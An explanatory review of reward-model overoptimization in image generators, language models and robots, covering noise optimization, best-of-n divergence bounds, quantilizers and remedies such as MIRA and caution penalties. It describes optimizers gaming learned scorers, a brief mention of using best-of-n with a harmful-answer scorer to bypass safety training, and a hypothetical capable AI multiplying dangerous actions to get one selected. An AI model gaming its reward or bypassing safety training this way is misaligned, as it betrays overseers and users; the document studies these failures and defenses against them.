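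In longer runs, Liu and colleagues report "spurious object insertion or stylistic drift", meaning that the generator added things nobody had asked for or changed the style of the picture. They also warn that a scorer working on the generator's compressed representation of an image may miss faults in the pixels. These failures are harder to spot than static because each picture can look plausible. An extra object or a change of style becomes a problem when it recurs across many prompts, which a person can't see from one image.

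### What happens when the optimizer adjusts the noise

Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, used a version of FLUX that turns noise into an image in a single pass. They optimized the noise for the aesthetic score over 500 steps, using prompts that name animals. Every 100 steps they also measured HPSv2 and ImageReward, which the optimizer didn't use.

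With no constraint on the noise, the aesthetic score rose while the HPSv2 and ImageReward scores fell steadily, and the images developed cartoon-like artifacts. HPSv2 and ImageReward are also learned scorers, and HPSv2 comes from the same CLIP family as the aesthetic predictor, so they probably share some of its errors. This makes their fall convincing evidence of exploitation, whereas a rise would have been weaker evidence of real improvement.

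The usual remedy is to penalize noise that doesn't look like a random draw from a bell curve. Several penalties check only a few summary numbers. The length penalty compares the length of the noise vector with its expected value, and a KL penalty does the same for the noise's mean and variance. As with DOODL's rescaling, patterned noise can pass these checks. For example, a checkerboard of +1s and −1s has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and the right length. A penalty on kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are, would detect this checkerboard, since its kurtosis is 1 and a bell curve's is 3. But it would miss other patterns that have the right mix of values in a non-random order.

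Hwang and colleagues therefore added a check on the power spectrum, which measures the strength of variation at each spatial frequency. The spectrum is flat for random noise but concentrated in very few frequencies for a checkerboard. They started the optimizer from a checkerboard and used each penalty to pull it toward random noise. After 10,000 steps, the length, kurtosis and KL penalties left a visible pattern, while their own penalty removed it. An earlier penalty, PRNO, which compares correlations between parts of the noise, did better than those three but still gave images with unnatural textures.

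In the aesthetic test, their penalty gave the highest aesthetic score and also the highest HPSv2 and ImageReward scores. So a better constraint on the noise let the optimizer go further before quality suffered. They warn, though, that a low penalty doesn't guarantee the noise looks random.

Even a perfect test of randomness would not give full protection. The noise behind a one-in-a-billion exploit is an ordinary draw that would pass nearly any test, so the optimizer could still search for it.

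### MIRA's argument about image space

Zhai and colleagues make a different objection, that limiting changes to the noise doesn't limit changes to the image. Their Proposition 1 states that closeness in noise space does not imply closeness in the distribution of images. They prove it with a toy generator that has a single number in place of an image. It starts from a number z and repeats T steps of

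new x = θ·x + fresh noise with standard deviation σ

where θ is a constant greater than 1, standing in for the network. Multiplying by θ at every step turns the starting point z into θ^T·z, and the fresh noise builds up along the way. The finished output follows a bell curve centred on θ^T·z, with variance σ²(θ^2T − 1)/(θ² − 1). Two starting points z₁ and z₂ give bell curves with the same width and different centres, and the KL divergence between them is

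KL = θ^2T·(θ² − 1) / (2σ²·(θ^2T − 1)) × (z₁ − z₂)²

With σ = 0.1, 20 steps and starting points only 0.2 apart, the divergence is 2.5 nats for θ = 1.5 and 16 nats for θ = 3. Since θ can be arbitrarily large, limiting the distance between starting points does not bound the divergence across all generators.

For any one generator, however, θ is fixed and the divergence shrinks with the square of the distance, so a tight enough limit on the noise would work. Nobody knows how tight it should be for a real network. Adding steps makes little difference, because the fraction θ^2T/(θ^2T − 1) is already close to 1.

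The proposition also concerns noise that stays close to its starting point. Penalties such as PRNO and the one from Hwang and colleagues favor noise that looks random, however far it is from its starting point, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. Zhai and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence against PRNO than the proof is.

MIRA, the alternative from Zhai and colleagues, maximizes the score minus β times an estimate of the KL divergence between the images from the adjusted noise and the images from the original noise. Calculating the divergence exactly is infeasible, so they estimate it from the diffusion model's gradients. For both the original and the adjusted noise, they add up the squared length of the gradient at each step, weighted by the noise variance, and then subtract the adjusted total from the original total. The estimate is rough because it can be negative,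 unlike a KL divergence, and can be zero for two quite different images. They leave analyzing how tight it is to future work.

They compared MIRA with other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 45 animal prompts. DNO is noise optimization with the PRNO penalty, and both it and MIRA ran for 50 steps. CLIPScore measures the match between the image and the prompt, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the method's image to the original model's:

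| Method | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.37 | – | – |
| DDPO (weights changed) | 5.62 | 24.9 | 51% |
| Best of 50 samples | about 6.1 | 24.1 | 56% |
| DNO (noise optimized) | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% |
| MIRA (noise optimized) | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% |

DNO raised the aesthetic score by far the most, but GPT-4o rated its images lower than the untouched ones. Zhai and colleagues also used CLIP features to measure the distance between each method's images and a batch from the original model. The distance was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA. When they optimized for darkness instead of the aesthetic score, DNO returned almost completely black images and left out a white cat the prompt had asked for.

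In a study, 100 volunteers preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80% of comparisons. On the newer SDXL model, with HPSv2 as the score, MIRA's share fell to 56%. The gap on the older model was large partly because DNO was optimized much further, to a score of 9.04 compared with MIRA's 5.65. A fairer test would stop DNO at 5.65 too. GPT-4o was also instructed to avoid overly vibrant colours and extreme sharpening, the faults MIRA aims to prevent.

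MIRA gains so little partly because its penalty is stricter than the problem requires. The penalty compares the new image with the images from one starting noise, but the aim is to stay within the full range of images the original model makes. It would penalize a better photograph of the same fly from another angle, even if the original model often makes such images.

### What happens when the optimizer only picks samples

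Best-of-n sampling raised the aesthetic score more than MIRA did, and it never changed the generator or its noise. The gains shrink quickly, however. The average was 6.04 for 30 samples, 6.08 for 40 and 6.11 for 50, compared with 5.37 for one. (Another of the paper's tables lists 6.04 for 50.)

Zhai and colleagues compared MIRA with best-of-50 at equal running time, and GPT-4o chose MIRA on 24 of 45 prompts (53%), about what chance would give. They also tested methods that run several generations in parallel, periodically dropping the weak ones and copying the promising ones. MIRA won 58% of comparisons against one of these, FK Steering, and lost 62% against another, DAS. Peak memory use was 2.6 gigabytes for best-of-50, 9 for MIRA, and more than 20 for the parallel methods.

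Sample search can't find images that the prior almost never makes. Best-of-50 reached a darkness score of 0.35, while DNO reached 1.04. Sampling's lower score was an advantage here, because the highest-scoring images were nearly black. But sampling would also miss images people wanted if they were equally rare.

The samples with the highest predicted scores were not clearly better either. GPT-4o chose the top-scoring image of 30 over the original on 51% of prompts, and the top-scoring image of 50 on 56%. Selecting with this weak scorer helped little, but it also did little harm because the choice was only among ordinary images.

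### Which remedies prevent exploitation, and which delay it?

| Remedy | What it limits | Effect in the tests or in theory |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on the generator | Distance between the tuned and original distributions | Caps exploitation at a level that the penalty weight sets |
| Continued training on real images | Forgetting of real images | Weak brake on new, unrealistic images |
| Simple noise penalties | Length, mean and variance of the noise | Partial; artifacts remain |
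| Noise penalty with power spectrum | Patterns in the noise as well | Other scores stayed highest over 500 steps |
| Image-space penalty (MIRA) | Distance from the original noise's images | Prevents large drift over 50 steps, with little gain in score |
| Several scorers | Errors that the scorers don't share | Delays exploitation |
| Early stopping | Total amount of optimization | Avoids later damage without correcting the scorer |

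With a KL penalty, unlike with early stopping, the generator should go no further than the tilted distribution however long training runs. That distribution may itself favour exploits if the penalty weight is too low.

Continued training on real images is a weaker constraint than a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. It deters a generator from neglecting real images but penalizes it only slightly for giving some probability to bad ones. If a tuned generator makes an exploit 10% of the time and otherwise matches the real data perfectly, every real image is only 10% less probable, which raises the loss by −ln 0.9, or about 0.11 nats. If the original model made that exploit once in a million images, the KL divergence from the original is about 1.06 nats, ten times as much.

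Combining scorers helps when their errors differ. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, HPS and the object detector together gave steadier gains than either alone, but the images were still oversaturated and full of artifacts. Neither scorer reliably detected artifacts, so adding their scores didn't help with that problem.

Ba and colleagues tested weighted sums of four scorers (CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP) and counted how often the tuned image beat the original on all four. If each comparison were an independent coin flip, this would happen 6% of the time. It happened 8% of the time after training on HPS alone, 12% to 13% with the four weighted sums, and nearly 14% with HP alone. Combining the scorers therefore did no better than using HP alone, probably because the weaker scorers added their own errors. On two sets of human comparisons, HP matched people's choices 88% of the time and CLIP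 60%.

They blame much of the trouble on using one global target when some prompts allow higher scores than others. But the usual loss is a constant minus the score, and the constant doesn't affect the gradient, so the target itself can't be the cause. The trouble is that the loss keeps pushing the score up even after it reaches the highest value a good image for that prompt can get.

The PG-OT method sets a target for each prompt. Before training, the original model makes 50 images per prompt, and the method keeps those that no other image beats across the scorers. Training then pulls new images toward the scores of the ones it kept. This constrains the optimizer to scores that the prior has already reached, much as best-of-50 does. A later stage, which uses only ICT and HP, weakens this constraint by letting the targets rise with the tuned model's own best images.

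PG-OT beat the original model on all four scorers 17% of the time. Ten annotators preferred its images to the original model's in 76% of comparisons, and to those of a model trained on HP alone in 61%. The same team built ICT and one of the two datasets on which it rated the scorers as strong or weak, which is a reason for caution.

PG-OT also includes a form of early stopping. At regular intervals, GPT-4o inspects sample images for signs of collapse. If it finds any, training drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. Early stopping needs a signal like this in addition to the score being optimized. In the run that trained on CLIP alone, the best place to stop was around step 200, but this was visible only in the HPS and HP scores. CLIP's own score was still rising at step 400.

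## How far can best-of-n sampling move from the base policy?

In the aesthetic-score experiments, best-of-50 sampling never came near the almost black images that noise optimization found, even when images were scored on darkness. This is because n limits how far the selected outputs can stray from the base policy, and that limit can be calculated without knowing anything about the scorer.

### How the divergence grows with n

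For each output, let u be the fraction of the base policy's draws that score below it, so an output with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of draws. Assume for now that no two draws tie. Then for a single draw from the base policy, u is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1.

An output's quantile u is the fraction of single draws it beats. The best of n draws falls below a given u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n. The derivative of this probability is n·u^(n−1), compared with 1 for a single draw, so selection multiplies the likelihood of an output at u by n·u^(n−1). With n = 4, the top output becomes four times as likely, the median output half as likely, and an output that beats only 10% of draws 1/250 as likely.

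The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average works out to −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL from the base policy (nats) | How often the scorer prefers the selected output to a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 512 | 5.24 | 99.8% |
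| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The last column is n/(n + 1), because the fresh draw is the best of all n + 1 draws with probability 1/(n + 1). Going from 64 draws to 512 takes eight times as much computation and adds only about 2 nats.

### Why the formula is an upper bound

Several papers on language models used this formula as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy that outputs heads or tails with equal probability and a scorer that prefers heads. Best-of-n returns heads with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

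The formula fails here because draws of the same output tie. It treats a draw at u = 0.99 as further from the base policy than a draw at u = 0.51, but both are heads. Merging outcomes can lower a KL divergence but never raise it, so the formula still gives an upper bound. Different outputs with equal scores have the same effect if the sampler breaks ties at random. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) credit Youssef Mroueh with a proof of the bound that allows such ties.

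If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64, the error stays below 0.01 nats if no output is more likely than about 1 in 800,000. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones don't. With Google's Gemma 9B model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was already loose at n ≈ 20. Published comparisons that rely on the formula therefore overstate how far best-of-n moves from the base policy.

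The true divergence can also stay nearly constant over a wide range of n and then jump. In one of their examples, the highest-scoring of five outputs has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The divergence is about 1.4 nats at n = 100 and 1.8 at n = 1,000, but 5.7 at n = 10,000, when the sampler usually finds the rare output. If that output were an exploit, the small divergence at n = 100 would not predict what happens at larger n.

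### A limit on every output

Best-of-n can only return an output that it has drawn. If the base policy produces an output with probability p, the chance of drawing it at least once in n attempts is at most n·p, so best-of-n can make no output more than n times as likely. This cap on the density ratio holds even if scores tie or the scorer is badly wrong. At n = 1,000, an exploit with a base probability of one in a million stays below one in a thousand. Best-of-1,000 also has a KL divergence from the base policy of at most 5.91 nats, but that KL limit alone would let the exploit appear almost half the time.

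The size of the scorer's mistake doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. In the toy case with three outputs, doubling the exploit's score made it dominate the tilted distribution at a much smaller λ, but best-of-100 returns it 1% of the time whether its score is 5, 10 or a million.

The cap also applies to a group of outputs. In the comments on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a LessWrong post, one reader asked whether a very capable AI could generate thousands of trivial variations on a dangerous action to get one selected. This doesn't help if the draws come from a fixed distribution, because the variations share the probability that the distribution gives the group.

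Best-of-n sampling gives little protection against an exploit if the probability p that the base policy produces it is not small enough. If p is 1% and the scorer prefers the exploit to every other output, best-of-100 will select it 63% of the time. Beirami and colleagues note that an attacker can also get around a model's safety training effectively by using best-of-n with a scorer that rewards harmful answers. Finding a harmful answer that has probability p takes about 1/p attempts.

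### Quantilizers

The idea of limiting an optimizer by a ratio predates its use with language models. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The designer chooses a trusted distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected score and samples from the top fraction q, using the trusted distribution's weights. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top 10%.

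A q-quantilizer makes each action in the top-scoring fraction q of the trusted distribution 1/q times as likely and every other action impossible. Suppose each action also carries some harm, never negative, that the score leaves out. Average harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, and no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, so average harm can't grow by more than that either. A 0.01-quantilizer therefore does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the trusted distribution. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. By the same argument, best-of-n multiplies average harm by at most n.

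Taylor also proved that no agent with the same guarantee has a higher expected score than the quantilizer. If an agent makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, the guarantee fails when all the harm lies in that action. An agent that respects this cap gets the highest expected score by giving the top-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

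A developer can build a quantilizer by drawing from the base policy until an output's score passes a threshold. Beirami and colleagues call this procedure "rewind-and-repeat". It takes 1/q draws on average, and its KL divergence from the base policy is ln(1/q). This makes a direct comparison with best-of-n possible, assuming no ties:

| Method | Cap on the ratio | KL (nats) | Average u of the result |
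|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 3.62 | 0.990 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.995 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.027 | 37 | 3.62 | 0.987 |

The quantilizer scores higher than best-of-n when both have the same cap, but lower when both have the same KL divergence. The differences are small, and one commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* called best-of-n "almost as good" and simpler. Best-of-n also doesn't need a threshold, which a developer would have to estimate separately for each prompt.

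*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) turns the harm bound into a guarantee on true quality. Suppose human demonstrators average 10 points on the score and lose 0.1 points on average through faults the score doesn't measure. If a 0.1-quantilizer averages 20 points on the score, its hidden loss is at most 0.1/0.1, or 1 point, which leaves at least 19. If a 0.01-quantilizer averages 24, its hidden loss could reach 10, which guarantees only 14. Pure imitation gives 9.9. The best q is therefore intermediate, and it depends on how fast the score rises as q shrinks.

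These figures assume that the unmeasured part of quality is never positive. If it can add up to 1 point to some actions, the 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee drops from 19 points to 10, because the demonstrators' unmeasured gains may have offset larger unmeasured losses. If the unmeasured part has no upper limit, only imitation has any guarantee. In the LessWrong post *When to use quantilization*, Carey doubts that the assumption fits a fully general autonomous agent, whose actions could have enormous effects in either direction, but thinks it may fit some narrower tasks.

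He also points out a problem with designs that look similar, such as an agent that maximizes the score plus a bonus for actions that are probable under the demonstrations. Such an agent usually takes the same action every time. If the demonstrators took that action once in a million times, the ratio is a million, and the harm bound is a million times weaker than the bound for imitation.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score given to the agent differed from the real goal. In the pinball game, an agent can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Agents trained purely on the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including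 pinball, the only task where the theory applied. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best few recorded games, so they only approximated the distribution described in the theory.

### Softer selection

In ordinary best-of-n, lowering n is the only way to stay closer to the base policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a second setting, λ. The sampler draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ·score). At λ = 0 the choice ignores the scores, which gives the base policy. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If λ stays fixed and n grows, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution.

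For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence between the tilted distribution and soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n, where sinh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/2. At λ = 5, this bound is 0.37 nats for 100 draws and 0.04 for 1,000. At λ = 10, it is still 5.5 nats for 1,000 draws, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 55,000. Matching a strongly tilted distribution takes many draws because it concentrates on outputs that are rare under the base policy.

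Soft best-of-n's failure to match the tilted distribution can be useful. At λ = 4 in the toy case, the tilted distribution returned the exploit 74.8% of the time. Soft best-of-100 with the same λ returns it at most 1% of the time, because it can only return outputs it has drawn. The two differ most when the tilted distribution favours outputs rarer than about 1 in n under the base policy.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, avoid the second setting by making the number of draws random. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. Averaging n·u^(n−1) over these values of n gives

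(μu + 1)·e^(μ(u − 1))

as the factor by which an output at u becomes more likely. The exponential is a tilt with u as the score, and μu + 1 changes slowly in comparison. The largest possible factor is μ + 1, which is also the average number of draws. Compared with a tilted distribution that reaches the same average u, Best-of-Poisson uses at most 0.007 nats of extra divergence at any μ.

Ordinary best-of-n is already close by this standard. When u is near 1, ln u is approximately u − 1, so n·u^(n−1) is nearly an exponential too, with λ about equal to n. The extra divergence is about 0.02 nats at n = 4 and 0.002 at n = 16. In practice, the gain from Best-of-Poisson is finer control, because μ can be any positive number, so a developer can choose an average of 1.3 draws.

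These figures treat u itself as the score, but the raw scores can be far less evenly spread. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three outputs whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and whose scores are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. In this example, ordinary best-of-n stays clearly short of the best possible trade-off between score and divergence until n reaches about 50, while adjusting λ can keep the soft version close to it at every n.

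### Selecting at every step

Developers can also apply best-of-n to each token of a text or each decision of a robot, instead of to the finished result. This gives much higher scores for the same amount of computing. Suppose a task has 40 independent steps, each with a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the result's score is the average of these. Keeping the best of 75 complete attempts gives about 0.61 on average, because good and bad steps largely cancel within each attempt. Keeping the best of 75 candidates at each step gives about 0.99. Both methods generate 3,000 steps.

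Repeated selection within a sequence weakens the limits on exploitation. Each selection can multiply a probability by up to n, so T selections can multiply the probability of a whole sequence by up to n^T. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most the average number of selections times the single-selection formula. With n = 75, one selection contributes up to 3.33 nats, and 40 selections up to 133. A sampler that chose among complete sequences would need about 10^58 of them to reach 133 nats.

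The effect on an exploit depends on how the exploit is spread over the steps. If it is a single action that the base policy takes with a probability of one in a million at each step, a robot using stepwise best-of-75 takes it at most 0.3% of the time over all 40 steps. Suppose instead that the exploit requires one particular action at every step, and the base policy takes each of these actions 10% of the time. The base policy then completes the chain once in 10^40 attempts. If the scorer rates the right action highest each time, stepwise best-of-75 completes it about 98.5% of the time, and no single action looks unusual.

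Taylor's guarantee has the same gap, and MIRI warns in its summary that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the decisions are separate and their harms add up, the total harm still grows by at most a factor of n. But if the harm comes from the decisions in combination, the factors for each decision multiply, as a commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* noted about an agent that trades shares every day. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to chains of decisions and shows how to compute the policy efficiently, but it assumes that the harms are independent.

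The 133 nats can also exaggerate how much the robot's movement changed, because KL divergence measures how strongly the selection favoured some candidates over others. When the robot's actions are continuous, such as joint angles, two candidates almost never tie, so each selection adds its full 3.33 nats even if all 75 candidates are within a millimetre of each other.

### Training on selected outputs

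Running best-of-n for every request takes a lot of compute, so developers often train a model to imitate the selected outputs, which is called distillation. Beirami and colleagues give the example of Llama 2, which Meta fine-tuned on best-of-n outputs. The distilled model can then serve as the base policy for another round of best-of-n.

Repeated rounds compound much as repeated steps do. If the student copies the selected distribution perfectly, the probability that its output scores below the original policy's u-quantile is u^n. Taking the best of n draws from the student raises this to the power n again, giving u^(n²). After k rounds against the same scorer, the result matches best-of-n^k from the original policy. With n = 4, each round moves the policy by only 0.64 nats, but five rounds match best-of-1,024, with a divergence of 5.9 nats. Ten rounds match best-of-1,048,576, so an exploit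 that the original policy produced once in a million outputs appears 65% of the time if the scorer rates it highest.

Best-of-n sampling can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy, but a student network trained on the selected outputs can exceed that limit because it copies them imperfectly. Best-of-n can't return an output that the base policy never draws, whereas the student may generalize from the outputs it was shown. If many of the selected answers are longer than average, for instance, it may learn to write answers longer than any in its training data. The student can then make some outputs more than n times as likely as the base policy does after a single round, and detecting this requires comparing the two models' probabilities directly.

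## Does best-of-n sampling still exploit reward models?

Best-of-n sampling can make a bad output at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy. This cap doesn't measure quality, so checking whether the selected outputs are better than ordinary ones requires human ratings, correct answers or a stronger scorer. Since 2020, researchers making such comparisons have often found that true quality rises at small n and falls at larger n, including in experiments from 2026.

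### Summaries that people liked less

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fitted a reward model to people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They took a language model trained to imitate the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts, and tuned it against the reward model with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. Moderate tuning worked well. People preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation.

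"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" tested how far policies could be optimized against an earlier version of its reward model by weakening the KL penalty in steps. People compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' authors. As the penalty weakened, people liked the policies' summaries more at first and then less and less, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

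A policy that had moved about 250 nats from the base policy wrote nearly every summary to the same template. Many began with someone who "stubbornly postponees" something and ended with "pls halp". The summaries were long and badly written but still gave the gist of each post.

Those summaries came from reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling with n up to 2,048, which stays within 6.6 nats of the base policy. They selected summaries with their reward models and, for comparison, with ROUGE, a formula that measures word overlap with a human-written summary. With ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level. When best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward-model score, people judged their summaries about equally good, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the base policy. Quality therefore depended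 more on the increase in score than on the distance from the base policy.

Some of the reward models' errors involved text that any base policy could easily write. For posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, the smaller reward model preferred the summary with "What should I do?" added at the end in about 66% of comparisons, and the larger one did so in about 25%.

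### Replacing people with a gold scorer

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every level of optimization, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score as the measure of true quality.

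They fitted simple curves to the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and the base policy's average score is set to zero, then

best-of-n: gold score = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(α − β·log d)

α describes the early gain and β how quickly it wears off. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at n = 32, or 2.5 nats, it would fall back to the base policy's level at 10 nats, or about n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions at values up to 60,000. On the reinforcement-learning curve, quality returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

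Larger proxies were harder to exploit. As proxies grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, β fell smoothly and the peak gold score rose. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the larger policy exploited it about as much as the smaller one. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

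The KL penalty was also less useful than its role in the theory suggests. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a stronger penalty made the policy stop closer to the base policy. It raised the proxy score at any given distance but left the gold score there unchanged, so it acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Gao and colleagues also considered why quality falls at all. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise follow bell curves with equal variance. A response rated 2 points above average then has an expected gold score only 1 point above average. Higher-rated responses are still better on average, so selecting harder never lowers expected quality, and this kind of noise can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to responses unlike those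 in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers always won in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

The gold scorer is itself a learned model, so these experiments miss any error it shares with the proxies or with the people whose choices trained it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a much larger gold scorer, with 70 billion parameters, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They propose a new law that also accounts for the amount of preference data, and report that it explains 97% to 99% of the variation for both best-of-n and a tilted distribution.

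### Wrong answers that score well

Problems with checkable answers need no gold scorer. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) generated up to 512 answers per question with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta language model, and used a reward model to choose one. The questions came from GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning puzzles). All three reward models they tried on GSM8K showed the familiar rise and fall.

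They also proposed a remedy called caution, which lowers the rating of answers that look unusual to the reward model:

1. The base policy answers a set of training questions, which gives a collection of typical answers.
2. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features for these answers.
3. For each new candidate, the network's prediction error measures how unusual the answer is.
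4. The sampler subtracts a multiple of this error from the candidate's rating and picks the highest result.

This table shows accuracy at the best n and at n = 512, with the main reward model they studied:

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Caution only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
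| Reward model and caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, penalizing atypical answers removed most of the decline in accuracy and raised the peak. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy as improving steadily with n, although the combined rule still loses 1.5 points from its peak. On the other two sets, the sampler did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer. Adding the reward model back on BigBench-Hard lowered accuracy by 11 points at n = 512, so the penalty only partly offset the errors of a reward model that was bad at the task. The small network's usefulness on these two sets is more impressive because it had learned only from GSM8K answers.

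In one of their examples, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the question asks how much more Raymond does than David. The reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was a long, orderly solution that halved David's total instead of Sarah's and got 50 instead of 100. Caution moved this answer down to 996th place. On another problem, it moved a short, correct answer from 976th place to first.

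The correct answer also followed the format the prompt required and the wrong one didn't, so some of the benefit of caution may come from favouring properly formatted answers rather than sound reasoning.

Training the small network to predict a random network's features instead of the reward model's lowered final accuracy on GSM8K from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty strength. Making the small network more powerful halved its prediction error but also lowered final accuracy, because it became good at predicting unusual answers too.

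These experiments used a small language model and small reward models. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that larger reward models would delay the decline. Other ways to strengthen the scorer include combining several reward models and training on adversarial examples.

### Robots with a faulty simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied best-of-n to a simulated robot arm. Their base policy was π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. At each decision, the policy proposed n short movements. A verifier simulated each one for five control steps and scored it, weighting safety and progress equally, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring movement. An episode could include up to 40 decisions.

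The verifier was a physics simulator rather than a learned scorer, so Khattar and colleagues could control its errors. In one version they added random errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. In the others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. A perfect verifier had none of these errors. They ran 60 task cases ten times each, and counted an episode as safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule, such as touching a simulated human hand:

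| Cases and verifier | n | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60, perfect verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60, average of the three faulty verifiers | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hard human-safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Soda handover, noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Banana placement, arm too unresponsive | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

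Overall, best-of-75 with a faulty verifier was slightly better than no selection. It achieved about half of a perfect verifier's gain in safe completion and a fifth of its reduction in violations. With noisy positions, the gain almost disappeared, and the rates were 44.5% for safe completion and 9.8% for violations.

Khattar and colleagues chose the three worsening cases after seeing the results, so the cases show that results can get worse but not how often this happens. On the soda task, successes fell from five in ten episodes to one in ten. Chance would produce a fall at least that large about 7% of the time, and there were many tasks to choose from. The evidence from the human-safety cases is stronger, because safe completion still fell from 77% to 64% when they ran each case 18 times. But the verifier's average score also fell between n = 30 and n = 75 in that group, so the decline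 doesn't fit the usual pattern of a rising score and falling quality.

A frying-pan task is a better example of exploitation. As n rose from 5 to 75 with noisy positions, the predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their score in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, but it always did with a perfect verifier and large n.

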